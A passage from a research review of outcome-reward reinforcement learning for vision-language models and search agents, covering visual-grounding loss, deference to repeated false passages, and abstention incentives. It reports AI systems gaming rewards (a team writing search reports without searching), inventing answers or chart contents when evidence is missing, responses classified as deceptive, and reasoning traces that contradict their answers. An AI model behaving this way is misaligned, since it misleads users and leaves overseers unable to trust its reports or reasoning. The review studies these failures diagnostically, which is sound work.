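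The 39 wrong answers that all three models shared do not look like a fixed guess, because they took 11 different values. The most frequent was 1, which appeared 14 times, always where the correct answer was −1. In 15 cases the models had the right number with the wrong sign, and in 21 they were one unit too high, counting the step from −1 to 1 as one unit (the two groups overlap). A model that ignored the plot would be unlikely to come this close so often. In many of these cases, the models had probably found the right point and misread its coordinate.

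That would still be a loss of visual skill, but it differs from answering from the prior. The analysis covers the blind-trained models and not the 400-step runs, so it is only weak evidence about what went wrong in those runs.

### Medical questions with the wrong scan

Zafar and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one with no medical training, one trained with RLVR on about 23,000 text-only medical questions, and one trained with RLVR on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with images. Another research group had trained and released the last two. Zafar and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and paired each question in turn with its own image, a gray canvas, and another image from the same benchmark.

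| | No medical training | Trained on text | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with own image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Right only with own image | 26.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Right only with swapped image | 14% | 16.5% | 13.3% |

They conclude that RLVR raised accuracy but weakened visual grounding. The image-trained model's answer stayed the same in 60.2% of cases after the image was swapped. They write that the model ignored the image in these cases, but this claim is too strong because the same answer can be correct for both images.

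Measured accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about nine questions out of 400. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives a margin of error of 6.8 points, so accuracy may not have risen at all. The fall in image sensitivity has better support, at 8.4 points with a margin of error of 6.9. These margins might be smaller if the calculation accounted for both models answering the same questions.

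About half of the drop in image sensitivity comes from questions where swapping the image only replaced one wrong answer with another, so that part is not a loss of useful vision. These switches, calculated by subtracting the last two rows of the table from image sensitivity, fell from 7.4% to 3.3% of questions. Cases in which the model was right only with the original image fell by 3.6 points, or about 14 questions in 400.

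The clearest result comes from PMC-VQA, the benchmark whose training questions the image-trained model had practiced on.

| Accuracy on PMC-VQA | No medical training | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Own image | 50% | 57% |
| Gray canvas | 29% | 48% |
| Swapped image | 25% | 44% |

Training raised accuracy by 7 points with the right image and by 19 points with a gray canvas or the wrong image, so the visual reliance score fell from 25 points to 13. Under the two-strategy formula, this means training improved the model's guessing much more than its reading. The model probably learned patterns in the dataset's wording and answers. The 19-point increase is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions.

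The two swap measures disagree on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. Both trained models scored 63%, up from 54%. In the image-trained model, image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, which Zafar and colleagues describe as a collapse. But its visual reliance score rose from 9 points to 17, and its blank drop rose from 10 to 19. If every changed answer switched between right and wrong, the correct image turned a wrong answer right on 26 questions before training and 23 after. It turned a right answer wrong on 17 questions before training and only 6 after. On that reading, the trained model changed its answer less often mainly because the correct image misled it less often.

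Training on images lowered accuracy on the other two benchmarks, from 62% to 60% on PathVQA (pathology) and from 60% to 55% on SLAKE (radiology). On PathVQA, the text-trained model scored higher with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). Zafar and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned text patterns that relevant images disrupt. However, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favor of the wrong images to 5 points in favor of the right ones. The model without medical training scored 62% with either set of images, so these questions may be a poor test of whether a model uses the image.

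All three models belong to one family, and there is only one trained model of each kind. The text-trained model's image sensitivity did not fall, so the outcome reward alone is unlikely to explain the drop in the image-trained model. The PMC-VQA training data is a more likely cause. In one example from Zafar and colleagues, the image-trained model was more careful than the text-trained one. When asked whether a liver was normal and given a chest X-ray in place of the abdominal CT scan, it replied that an X-ray could not answer the question. The text-trained model noted the same problem but still called the liver normal.

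### Losing the image during a long answer

A model may use the image well at the start of its reasoning and poorly by the end. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, call this *visual forgetting*. They interrupted the reasoning of three 7-billion-parameter models at commas, periods and line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose over the early part of the reasoning and then leveled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that rely heavily on vision, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

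Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the wrong answers of one of these models, Vision-R1. It attributed 55% of them mainly to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. In 32% of the misreadings, the model had given the right answer at some earlier interruption. They call this a loose measure, since a model that wavers between options gets several chances to be right. In a stricter test that interrupted the model once at a fixed point, stopping early corrected 4.5% to 8.8% of wrong answers, depending on the point. Stopping early also prevents the model from reaching some right answers. The accuracy curve reflects both effects, so the drop of about two points is the better estimate of the harm.

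Tian and colleagues attribute the harm to falling attention. As the reasoning continued, the share of the model's attention that went to the image shrank to almost nothing. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because attention shares add up to one and have to be spread over more words as the reasoning grows. The better evidence is that final accuracy rose by about 1.5 points when the researchers inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning. Simply training a model to pay more attention to the image barely helped, raising average accuracy on six benchmarks from 51.6% to 51.8%. Attention to the image is therefore a poor measure of how well a model uses it.

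None of this shows that reinforcement learning causes the drift. Tian and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B before they trained it. They inserted true and false statements about the image at successive points in its reasoning and asked it to judge them. It became steadily worse at this as its answer went on, until it was close to guessing.

Their plain GRPO run on that model is evidence about training, and it suggests the opposite. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 58.9% on MMStar and from 50.0% to 53.2% on HallusionBench. In Ye and colleagues' audit, an untrained three-billion-parameter model scored 55% on MMStar with images and 26% without them, which is no better than chance, so better guessing from the wording is unlikely to explain the MMStar gain. The HallusionBench gain is weaker evidence because the same model scored 47.5% there without images, compared with 59.8% with them.

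### Longer answers or worse vision?

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the broadest evidence that reasoning training can weaken perception. They compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight did worse than the originals on five tests of perception. In a comparison on four tests, the originals did best, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, then models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

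The reasoning models also write longer answers than the originals, which makes the gap hard to interpret. For example, a model might answer 70% of perception questions correctly when it writes 50 words and 66% when it writes 300, both before and after training. If training only lengthens its usual answer from 50 words to 300, its score drops by four points, even though its accuracy at any given length hasn't changed. To show that training itself weakened the model's vision, researchers would have to compare the two models at the same answer length.

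Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning models' answers by shifting their internal activations in a direction associated with longer reasoning. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell. The models did best on perception questions with short or moderate reasoning, while longer reasoning helped on mathematics questions. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered scores on both kinds of question, so the loss is not simply due to the presence of reasoning.

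This training does not always make answers longer, either. Tian and colleagues cite work by Xia and colleagues in which answers about images became shorter during reinforcement learning as accuracy rose. The eight models also differ in more than their training method. Their developers used from about 6,000 to 157,000 examples, with different mixes of perception and reasoning questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the type of training data affects the balance between perception and reasoning more than the amount does.

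### Evidence that reinforcement learning improves perception

As the previous section reported, Ye and colleagues' larger model gained 3.5 points in pair accuracy after 100 steps of training with real diagrams. On 600 new pairs that the researchers generated to check the result, it gained 3.8 points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.2). The blind-trained version gained 1.2 and 1.3 points on the two sets, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. The larger model's improvement is small and comes from a single training run, but it held up on new images and depended on training with real diagrams.

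The title of *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim. MLLMs are multimodal large language models, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Most of the paper's experiments use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, so they do not test an outcome reward. In one exception, Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, for 1,500 steps each.

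| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Charts and printed text | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| Vision-centered questions | 58.0 | 61.4 |
| Knowledge questions | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Recognizing objects from the encoder's features | 52.0 | 53.9 |

The last row comes from a simple classifier trained on the output of the image encoder, which was detached from the language model. The result shows that GRPO's advantage lies partly in the encoder. The gains were largest on the tests that depend most on vision.

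This comparison does not show whether either method improved on the original model. If both damaged the model's vision and GRPO damaged it less, the table would look the same. Liu and colleagues rank the original models first, reinforcement learning second, and reinforcement learning combined with supervised fine-tuning last. That ranking is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, although the two papers' titles seem to contradict each other.

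Song and colleagues compared against an original encoder in another experiment. They trained an encoder on preference pairs as part of one language model, moved it to a new one and tested the combination on a range of visual questions. It scored 55.6 on average, against 52.4 with the original encoder. An encoder trained with supervised fine-tuning instead scored 54.6, so the preference training accounts for only about one point of the 3.2-point improvement.

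Two other papers give more evidence of how training changed models from their starting point. In *Vero* (2026), reinforcement learning on a broad set of visual reasoning questions raised a model's overall score by 4.8 points to 57.2, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 52.8, barely above the start. The overall score doesn't show how much of that gain came from better use of the images. *VisionFoundry* (2026) is more relevant because its training questions were about perception. After GRPO training with a right-or-wrong reward on 10,000 questions about synthetic images, three models matched or improved their earlier scores on vision benchmarks.

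### When perception improves more slowly than reasoning

A model's perception score can also rise but lag behind its reasoning score. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that score the two abilities separately. A model sees a picture of a Sudoku grid, or of a graph whose points it must color so that no two connected points match. It first writes out what the picture contains and then solves the puzzle. To measure reasoning alone, the researchers gave the model a correct description and let it continue from there.

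Wu and colleagues tested two small models on both puzzles, after supervised fine-tuning had taught the models the format. In all four cases, reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception. In one of these cases, they gave more weight to the words of the description, whose small share of the output (about 2%) could explain why training had less effect on perception. As the weight increased, perception accuracy fell from 22.6% under standard training to 15.4%, 14.2% and 2.2%.

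The researchers found a better explanation in the reward. Across 2,500 sampled answers in each case, the reward's correlation with a correct description was between 0.34 and 0.43, compared with 0.65 to 1.00 for correct reasoning. A perfect description earns nothing if the model then makes a mistake in solving the puzzle. In the coloring task, a description must list every connection to count as correct, but a model that misses one may still happen to produce a valid coloring and earn the full reward. The reward is thus a noisy measure of whether the model has read the picture correctly. It still improved perception in these experiments, so they show that training neglects this skill rather than destroying it.

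The size of the difference depends partly on how Wu and colleagues scored reasoning. For the correlations, they judged it against the model's own description of the picture. A misread Sudoku grid often has no valid solution, so a perception mistake can also count as a reasoning mistake, which makes the reasoning score track the reward more closely.

### What separates gains from losses

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the larger model improved at reading coordinates and the smaller one eventually got worse, but the larger model trained for only 100 steps. After 100 steps, the smaller model had gained 1.8 points (95% interval −0.7 to 4.4) and the larger one 3.5 points (1.3 to 5.8). These ranges overlap too much to show that model size made a difference. Larger models can also lose visual skill. Ye and colleagues cite work by Phan and colleagues in which training only on reasoning problems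 raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mathematics scores but pushed its score on outlining objects in images below its starting level.

A trainable image encoder does not seem to be enough to cause a loss. *VisionFoundry* left the whole three-billion-parameter Qwen model trainable, including its encoder, and scores on vision benchmarks held up or improved after 70 steps. A loss can also occur with a frozen encoder. Ye and colleagues froze the encoders of the small models they trained on gray canvases, yet pair accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.5. Since the encoders still delivered the same information, the language models must have become worse at using it.

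The evidence of harm is strongest for longer training, because the loss appeared late in both 400-step runs. Song and colleagues' GRPO run was almost four times as long and still beat supervised fine-tuning on vision tests. But without a score for the original model, that result can't show whether longer training is safe under other conditions.

The training questions probably matter as well. On PMC-VQA, the trained model could answer nearly half of the test questions without the right image, so its training evidently rewarded the use of patterns in the text. On the geometry questions, the small model answered only about 11% correctly with gray canvases even after training, so it needed the diagram in most cases. But it seldom had to find a named point on a grid and read its coordinate, because geometry diagrams usually print their lengths and angles as labels. The late loss in the long runs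 may therefore be ordinary forgetting of a skill that the training questions did not exercise. If so, some visual skills can decline even when nearly every training question requires the image.

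## Search agents, and answers given when evidence is missing

A search agent starts with only a question and has to find the evidence itself, whereas a vision-language model receives its image along with the question. The agent writes a query, reads the passages that a search engine returns, and then either searches again or answers. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a widely copied method for training such agents with an outcome reward. In its usual form, the agent searches 21 million short passages from Wikipedia, receives the three best matches for each query and may search up to four times. The reward is *exact match*, which is 1 if the final answer has the same words as the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

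This reward doesn't depend on the queries or the passages. Suppose an agent is asked when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. To answer from evidence, it has to find that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and then that Hearst entered the business in 1887. But it could also answer from memory without searching, stop at the first passage that mentions a year, find the right passage and disregard it, or find nothing useful and guess. In each case, it earns the full reward if the year happens to be right.

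### One false claim, eight times

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested what search agents do when the results keep repeating a false claim. For each of 1,114 questions that require facts from several articles, they identified the Wikipedia passage that states the answer, which they call the primary evidence. A language model then wrote short passages, called *echoes*, that assert a false answer without support. For the Flannery question, eight of these echoes gave the year as 1890. The agent could still find the genuine articles in the collection.

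The main measure, *conditional deference*, is the share of initially correct answers that an agent changes to the false answer after the echoes are added. With one echo, the share was 29% to 48%. With eight, it was 58% to 73% across five models without search training and seven released agents trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models did no better, with 63% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 61% for a seven-billion-parameter one.

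Yang and colleagues also made true echoes by putting the right answer into the same text. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, and eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Both kinds cut Search-R1's average number of searches from 2.49 to about 1.9, so the agent evidently tends to stop once a passage states an answer. On the Flannery question, it searched once, received three echoes and answered 1890. Asked who wrote a song, it searched again, but only for the name in the echoes. It found that this man was a songwriter and gave the false answer.

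These agents follow what they retrieved rather than falling back on a prior. Believing three passages that agree is reasonable for a reader who cannot see where any of them came from. But the agents mistakenly treat repetition as confirmation and stop before checking the article on Hearst.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

Search-R1 deferred to the echoes four to five percentage points more often than the seven-billion-parameter model from which Jin and colleagues trained it. The original model already showed most of this deference, though Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies it. The increase is uncertain because the original model answered only about 200 of the questions correctly without echoes, and Search-R1 about 300. If these are independent samples, the margin of error for the difference in deference is about nine points.

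The paper's main comparison shows a larger gap, 69.1% against 58.8%. Yang and colleagues also trained three models with exact-match rewards, and the results were mixed.

| Model | One echo, before → after training | Eight echoes, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% → 42.7% | 62.5% → 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 35.2% | 58.8% → 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% → 33.8% | 70.0% → 66.7% |

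Training raised deference to eight echoes in both Qwen models and lowered it slightly in Llama. With one echo, training lowered deference in two of the three models. Part of the increase in the Qwen models may come from their declining to answer much less often after training, since declining does not count as deferring.

### Evidence the agent never reaches

Yang and colleagues separated cases where the agent retrieved the primary evidence from cases where it did not, to find out when the echoes are harmful. The table covers questions that each version of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without echoes.

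| | Before training | After exact-match training |
|---|---|---|
| Found the evidence, one echo | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Found the evidence, eight echoes | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Deferred after finding it, eight echoes | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Deferred without finding it, eight echoes | 69.7% | 81.9% |

With eight echoes, both versions deferred less than half as often when they had found the evidence as when they had not. After finding the evidence, the three agents in this analysis deferred 25–34% of the time with eight echoes and 27–39% with one. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents' main problem is failing to find the evidence, because echoes fill the top search results and end the search early.

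Exact-match training also made the agent better at finding evidence. Overall deference is the average of the last two rows of the table, weighted by how often the agent finds the evidence. For the trained agent it is 0.312 × 33.7% + 0.688 × 81.9%, or about 67%. If that agent had found the evidence as rarely as the original model did, the figure would be 72%. Better searching therefore lowered deference by about five points, but the trained agent also accepted the echo more readily when its search failed, which raised deference by more than that.

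Even after the agent had found the evidence, about a third of the previously correct answers still switched. The questions on which an agent finds the evidence may also be easier. As a more direct test, Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen. This raised the share of questions on which it found the evidence from 14.0% to 29.5%. Yet it still deferred on 55.5%, and answered only 11.0% of all the questions correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to agents searching only for confirmation of the false answer, and partly to agents siding with the echoes even after retrieving the primary evidence.

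Allowing more searches did even less. With a limit of eight, Search-R1 still stopped after two on average. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups before the model reads them, cut the original model's deference from 58.8% to 22.8%. But accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 9.4%, because removing echoes does not retrieve the missing article. On the Flannery question, the filter removed the echoes and the agent abstained without looking up Hearst.

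### A team that stopped searching

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, describe an agent that stopped searching altogether. They trained a team in which one four-billion-parameter model plays three roles. A leader divides the question into subtasks, searchers look things up and write reports, and an answerer answers from the reports the leader selects. In one version, the searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer was correct. The table tracks this version's results on 1,000 questions held out from training.

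| Training step | Runs with a final answer | Runs without a search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.8% | 1.2% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 0.4% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 49.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 99.3% | 100% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 100% | 19.2% |

The team stopped searching between training steps 300 and 400. In the final test, none of 20,000 runs contained a search, but 99.5% still contained subtasks and search reports, so the searchers were writing reports without having looked anything up. Average accuracy across seven datasets was 17.8%, down from 28.6% before training. Many more runs finished after training, so a developer who tracked only that number would have seen a large improvement.

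The earlier two-strategy formula does not readily explain this collapse, because the team answered more questions correctly while it still searched. Two features of the training may have made guessing look better than it was. First, only half the runs at step 300 reached a final answer, and unfinished runs received no reward, so skipping searches may have been an easy way to finish. Second, a training run counted as successful if any of five candidate answers was right. This helps an agent that guesses, whose five answers are likely to differ, more than one that has found the answer and repeats it.

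Sun and colleagues tested neither explanation. They conclude that final-answer rewards did not keep the agent searching in this configuration, and they caution that the experiment does not isolate the effect of each training choice.

Their other results show that the collapse can be avoided. A simpler team, with one searcher and one answerer, improved from 25.1% to 36.1%, compared with 33.4% for Search-R1, which was trained from the same starting model. The two-agent team made 2.9 searches per question, and its searcher received 90% of its reward for the final answer and up to 10% for searching. The team that collapsed also had a small bonus for searching, but it went to the leader, which does not write the queries.

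### Why any guess pays

An agent that has searched and found nothing can still abstain. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ and abstaining earns 0. If the agent's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The table shows this calculation for four penalties, along with the average reward for an answer that is probably right and for one that is almost certainly wrong.

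| Penalty λ | Answer only if p exceeds | Average reward at p = 0.60 | Average reward at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.56 | −0.045 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.80 |

An agent that is 60% sure should answer if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, but abstain if λ is 3. Exact match gives wrong answers and abstentions the same reward, 0, so λ is zero and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues made the same argument in 2025 about right-or-wrong grading in general.

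Under GRPO, this incentive actively discourages abstention. When another attempt in the group is correct, an abstention gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. When no attempt is correct, the group provides no training signal, so the model isn't encouraged to abstain on questions it can't answer.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect by hiding the primary evidence and any related passages that gave away the answer, repeating the search until they found no more. They told the model in the prompt that it could abstain. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run. When asked for Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname with the evidence hidden, a trained agent made one up.

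Yang and colleagues cite a similar result outside search. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made reasoning models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Its remedy was to include such questions in the training data.

The released version of Search-R1 lost much less of its tendency to abstain. It almost never abstained under its own prompt, which doesn't mention the option, but when Yang and colleagues told it that it could abstain, it did so on 36.6% of the questions with deleted evidence. This is probably because it seldom abstained during training, so the reward had few abstentions to discourage. The models that lost the tendency had been trained with a prompt that offered the option.

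A high abstention rate on questions whose evidence has been deleted can also be misleading, because it doesn't by itself show that an agent notices the evidence is missing. When allowed to abstain, Search-R1 did so on 30.2% of questions with the evidence intact, only about six points less often than with the evidence deleted. The other models in this comparison, including those without search training, had gaps of only 5 to 10 points. Some abstentions with intact evidence are justified, because the agent may have failed to find it.

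Rewarding abstention does not guarantee it either. AWA-RL is a search agent trained with a reward meant to encourage abstention, but it never explicitly refused to answer any question in one of the two sets with deleted evidence. In 60% of these runs it requested a fifth search, one over the limit, and in 27% it guessed wrongly. With a limit of eight searches, it still abstained less than 1% of the time.

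### Training an agent to look past the copies

Yang and colleagues' remedy, also called EchoSpec, trains the agent on altered versions of the Wikipedia collection. Adding copies of the primary evidence, or echoes of a true or false claim, leaves the correct answer unchanged. Editing the primary evidence changes the correct answer, and deleting it means the agent should abstain. Because true and false echoes are worded identically apart from the answer, the agent cannot use style to tell which claims are true.

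The first stage teaches the agent to keep searching past the echoes, which the original model rarely does. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts the training questions using a note that names the articles it needs. Yang and colleagues keep a run only if the model found the evidence and answered correctly, or abstained after at least three searches when the evidence was missing. The model must also have discovered each article's name from the question or an earlier passage, and never mentioned the note. They then delete the note from the remaining 3,582 runs and fine-tune the smaller agent on them.

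This stage addresses the problem that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found in their puzzle games, where reinforcement learning failed to teach the model a better action that it rarely tried.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer after retrieving the primary evidence, or for abstaining when the evidence is deleted
- 0.25 for a correct answer without retrieving the evidence
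- 0 for abstaining when the question is answerable
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

The agent can also receive a bonus of up to 0.45, based only on which relevant articles it retrieved. The bonus is the same whether the agent answers or abstains, so it rewards searching without favoring either choice.

EchoSpec also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would remove the effect of the penalty's size. If two of five attempts abstain and three are wrong, dividing gives the abstentions an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong answers −0.82, however small the penalty is. Without the division, a penalty of 0.1 gives them +0.06 and −0.04. In an experiment that kept the division, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions.

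The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The last two rows come from seven standard question-answering sets without echoes.

| | Original model | Exact-match training | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred to one echo | 41.9% | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Deferred to eight echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Found the evidence, eight echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Correct, eight echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
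| Abstained, evidence deleted | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
| Correct, standard questions | 28.8% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| Correct when it answered, standard questions | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

With eight echoes present, EchoSpec halved the agent's deference to them and tripled its accuracy, but the agent still answered only one question in six correctly. Finding the evidence does not explain all of the gain, because Search-R1, when forced to search three times, found it slightly more often than the EchoSpec agent but answered fewer questions correctly. After finding the evidence, the EchoSpec agent deferred to eight echoes on only 6% to 13% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with about a third for the exact-match version.

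On the standard questions, the EchoSpec agent answered about 74% and declined the rest. Search-R1 got 22% of the declined questions right, so by being more cautious, the EchoSpec agent missed some correct answers but avoided a larger number of wrong ones.

The abstention result is more modest. When the evidence was deleted, the EchoSpec agent abstained less often than the original Qwen model, and it also abstained on 27.8% of questions with the evidence intact. The benefit was much clearer in the Llama model, where abstention on questions with deleted evidence rose from 5.0% to 52.5%, compared with 25.0% on questions with intact evidence. That result comes from a single training run.

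The agent's resistance to echoes also depended on which language model wrote them. It deferred to eight echoes on 19.0% of the questions it had previously answered correctly when the echoes came from the model that had written the training echoes, and on 38.8% when they came from a different model. The agent had probably learned, in part, to recognize the style of the training echoes. It still performed well with two search engines it had not used in training, deferring 29.4% and 25.1% of the time.

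When Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method, the two stages mattered most. Deference to eight echoes was 69.4% without the first stage and 47.2% without the second. It was 51.5% when the demonstrations came from the agent's own seven-billion-parameter starting model instead of the larger one. Removing the bonus for retrieval, or giving full reward for correct answers without evidence, changed deference by no more than the usual variation between runs.

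Setting the penalty to zero left deference at 29.3% but cut abstention on deleted evidence to 20.6%. The earlier threshold would predict no abstention at all with λ = 0. However, it assumes that every question is answerable, and EchoSpec pays 1 for abstaining when the evidence is gone. If the agent thinks this is the case with probability u, abstaining earns u on average. Answering is then better only if

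p > (λ + u) / (1 + λ)

where p is still the overall chance of being right. With no penalty and u = 0.25, the agent should answer only if it is more than 25% sure. Including unanswerable questions in training can therefore encourage abstention even without a penalty for errors.

### Missing images and broken tools in deployed models

OpenAI has applied a similar idea to a commercial model, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on tasks that it could not fully complete and rewarding it for admitting this. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or made it return errors. In others, OpenAI removed something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about. Earlier models had invented information in both situations.

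The table compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, the previous reasoning model. The missing-image test uses questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, with every chart removed. The first three rows give the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 |
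| Correctly abstaining on unanswerable questions (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The first two improvements are very large, but those tests closely resemble the tasks OpenAI trained the model on. The gain was only nine points on AbstentionBench (last row), which Kirichenko and colleagues designed with a broader range of unanswerable questions. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from the new reward. Asadi and colleagues found far higher rates of invented images in versions of GPT-5, but their questions and scoring differed from OpenAI's.

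The improvement on missing images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports the same kinds of test for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It divides the missing-image questions by whether the prompt strictly limits the form of the answer, for example to a single integer.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
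| Missing images, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The missing-image test now counted whether the model attempted an answer, so these rates may not be comparable with the 0.09 for gpt-5-thinking. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is easier to interpret because both rates come from the same test. OpenAI attributes the rise partly to GPT-5.2 following instructions such as "Only output an integer" even when it had no chart to read. That explains the especially high rate with strict formats, but not the 20-point rise with lenient ones.

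The broken-tool rate stayed near 9%, so the model did not become more likely overall to invent missing evidence. In OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary use, the overall rate of deceptive responses fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can evidently learn to report that a web page failed to load and still answer a question about a chart it never received.

The next model in the series showed a related weakness in health conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it asked for more context much less often than GPT-5.2. This made its answers more precise when the user had supplied enough information, but the model was worse at asking for details that might be missing.

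## Whether the written reasoning still matches the evidence and the answer

People often read a reasoning model's written steps, its *trace*, to find out what the answer is based on. That works only if the trace describes the evidence correctly and the answer comes from the trace. An outcome reward measures neither, so accuracy could rise while the traces become less reliable.

Suppose a chart shows 40 sales in May and 25 in June, and the question asks for the difference. The trace can fail in three ways:

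- *Misstatement*: the model writes that May's sales were 45.
- *Mismatch*: the model reads both bars correctly and works out 15, but gives 20 as its final answer.
- *Rationalization*: the model would have answered 15 whatever it wrote, and the trace only supplies a justification.

A reader can find a misstatement by comparing the trace with the chart, and a mismatch by comparing the trace with the answer. Rationalization may leave no sign in the text, so researchers have to change or remove the trace and see whether the answer changes. Studies use "faithfulness" for measures of different failures. For instance, the hallucinated visual reasoning rate counts visual claims that accompany an answer that stays the same when the image is swapped. It does not check whether those claims are true.

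### Correct answers that contradict their own reasoning

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on visual reasoning questions and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A judge model identified the conclusion each reasoning trace supported and compared it with the final answer. In one response, the trained model derived X = −11 and then gave the correct answer, 10.

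| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Correct and consistent with the trace | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| Correct but inconsistent with the trace | 1.7% | 6.2% |

Accuracy rose by 4.6 points overall, but the share of correct answers that agreed with their traces rose only temporarily, reaching about 51% after 20 to 30 steps and returning to its starting level by step 140. Early training therefore improved the answers without making them less consistent with their traces. Among all responses, right or wrong, mismatches between answer and trace rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. A smaller model, with three billion parameters, gave more correct but inconsistent answers from the start, and the share of such answers rose in both models.

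At the end of training, about a third of the inconsistent responses were correct, compared with nearly 60% of the consistent ones. A model might still learn to override its trace if it does so mainly when the trace has already gone wrong, for example when the trace's result is not among the options. Following the trace would then earn no reward, while overriding it would give the right answer about a third of the time.

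### False captions and false starts

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, also measured mismatches and altered the text to see what the answers depended on. They tested five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions tested simple visual skills, such as counting objects or judging which of two is closer. In one test, the prompt included a false caption, such as a statement that an image with one cat shows two. In another, the researchers began the model's written reasoning with a false statement and let the model continue.

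Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. Adding "but I could be wrong" to the false caption recovered some of the loss. Captions that contained the correct answer raised accuracy, but adding the same kind of disclaimer reduced the gain. When offered an "I'm not sure" option, the models rarely chose it, and their accuracy tended to fall.

Some models stayed accurate when their reasoning began with a false statement, but often they wrote a trace that supported the statement and then gave the correct answer anyway. The models that best withstood these false starts also had the most mismatches between trace and answer, even with ordinary prompts. A mismatch can therefore protect accuracy, because a bad trace does less harm when the answer does not depend on it, but the trace then no longer explains the answer.

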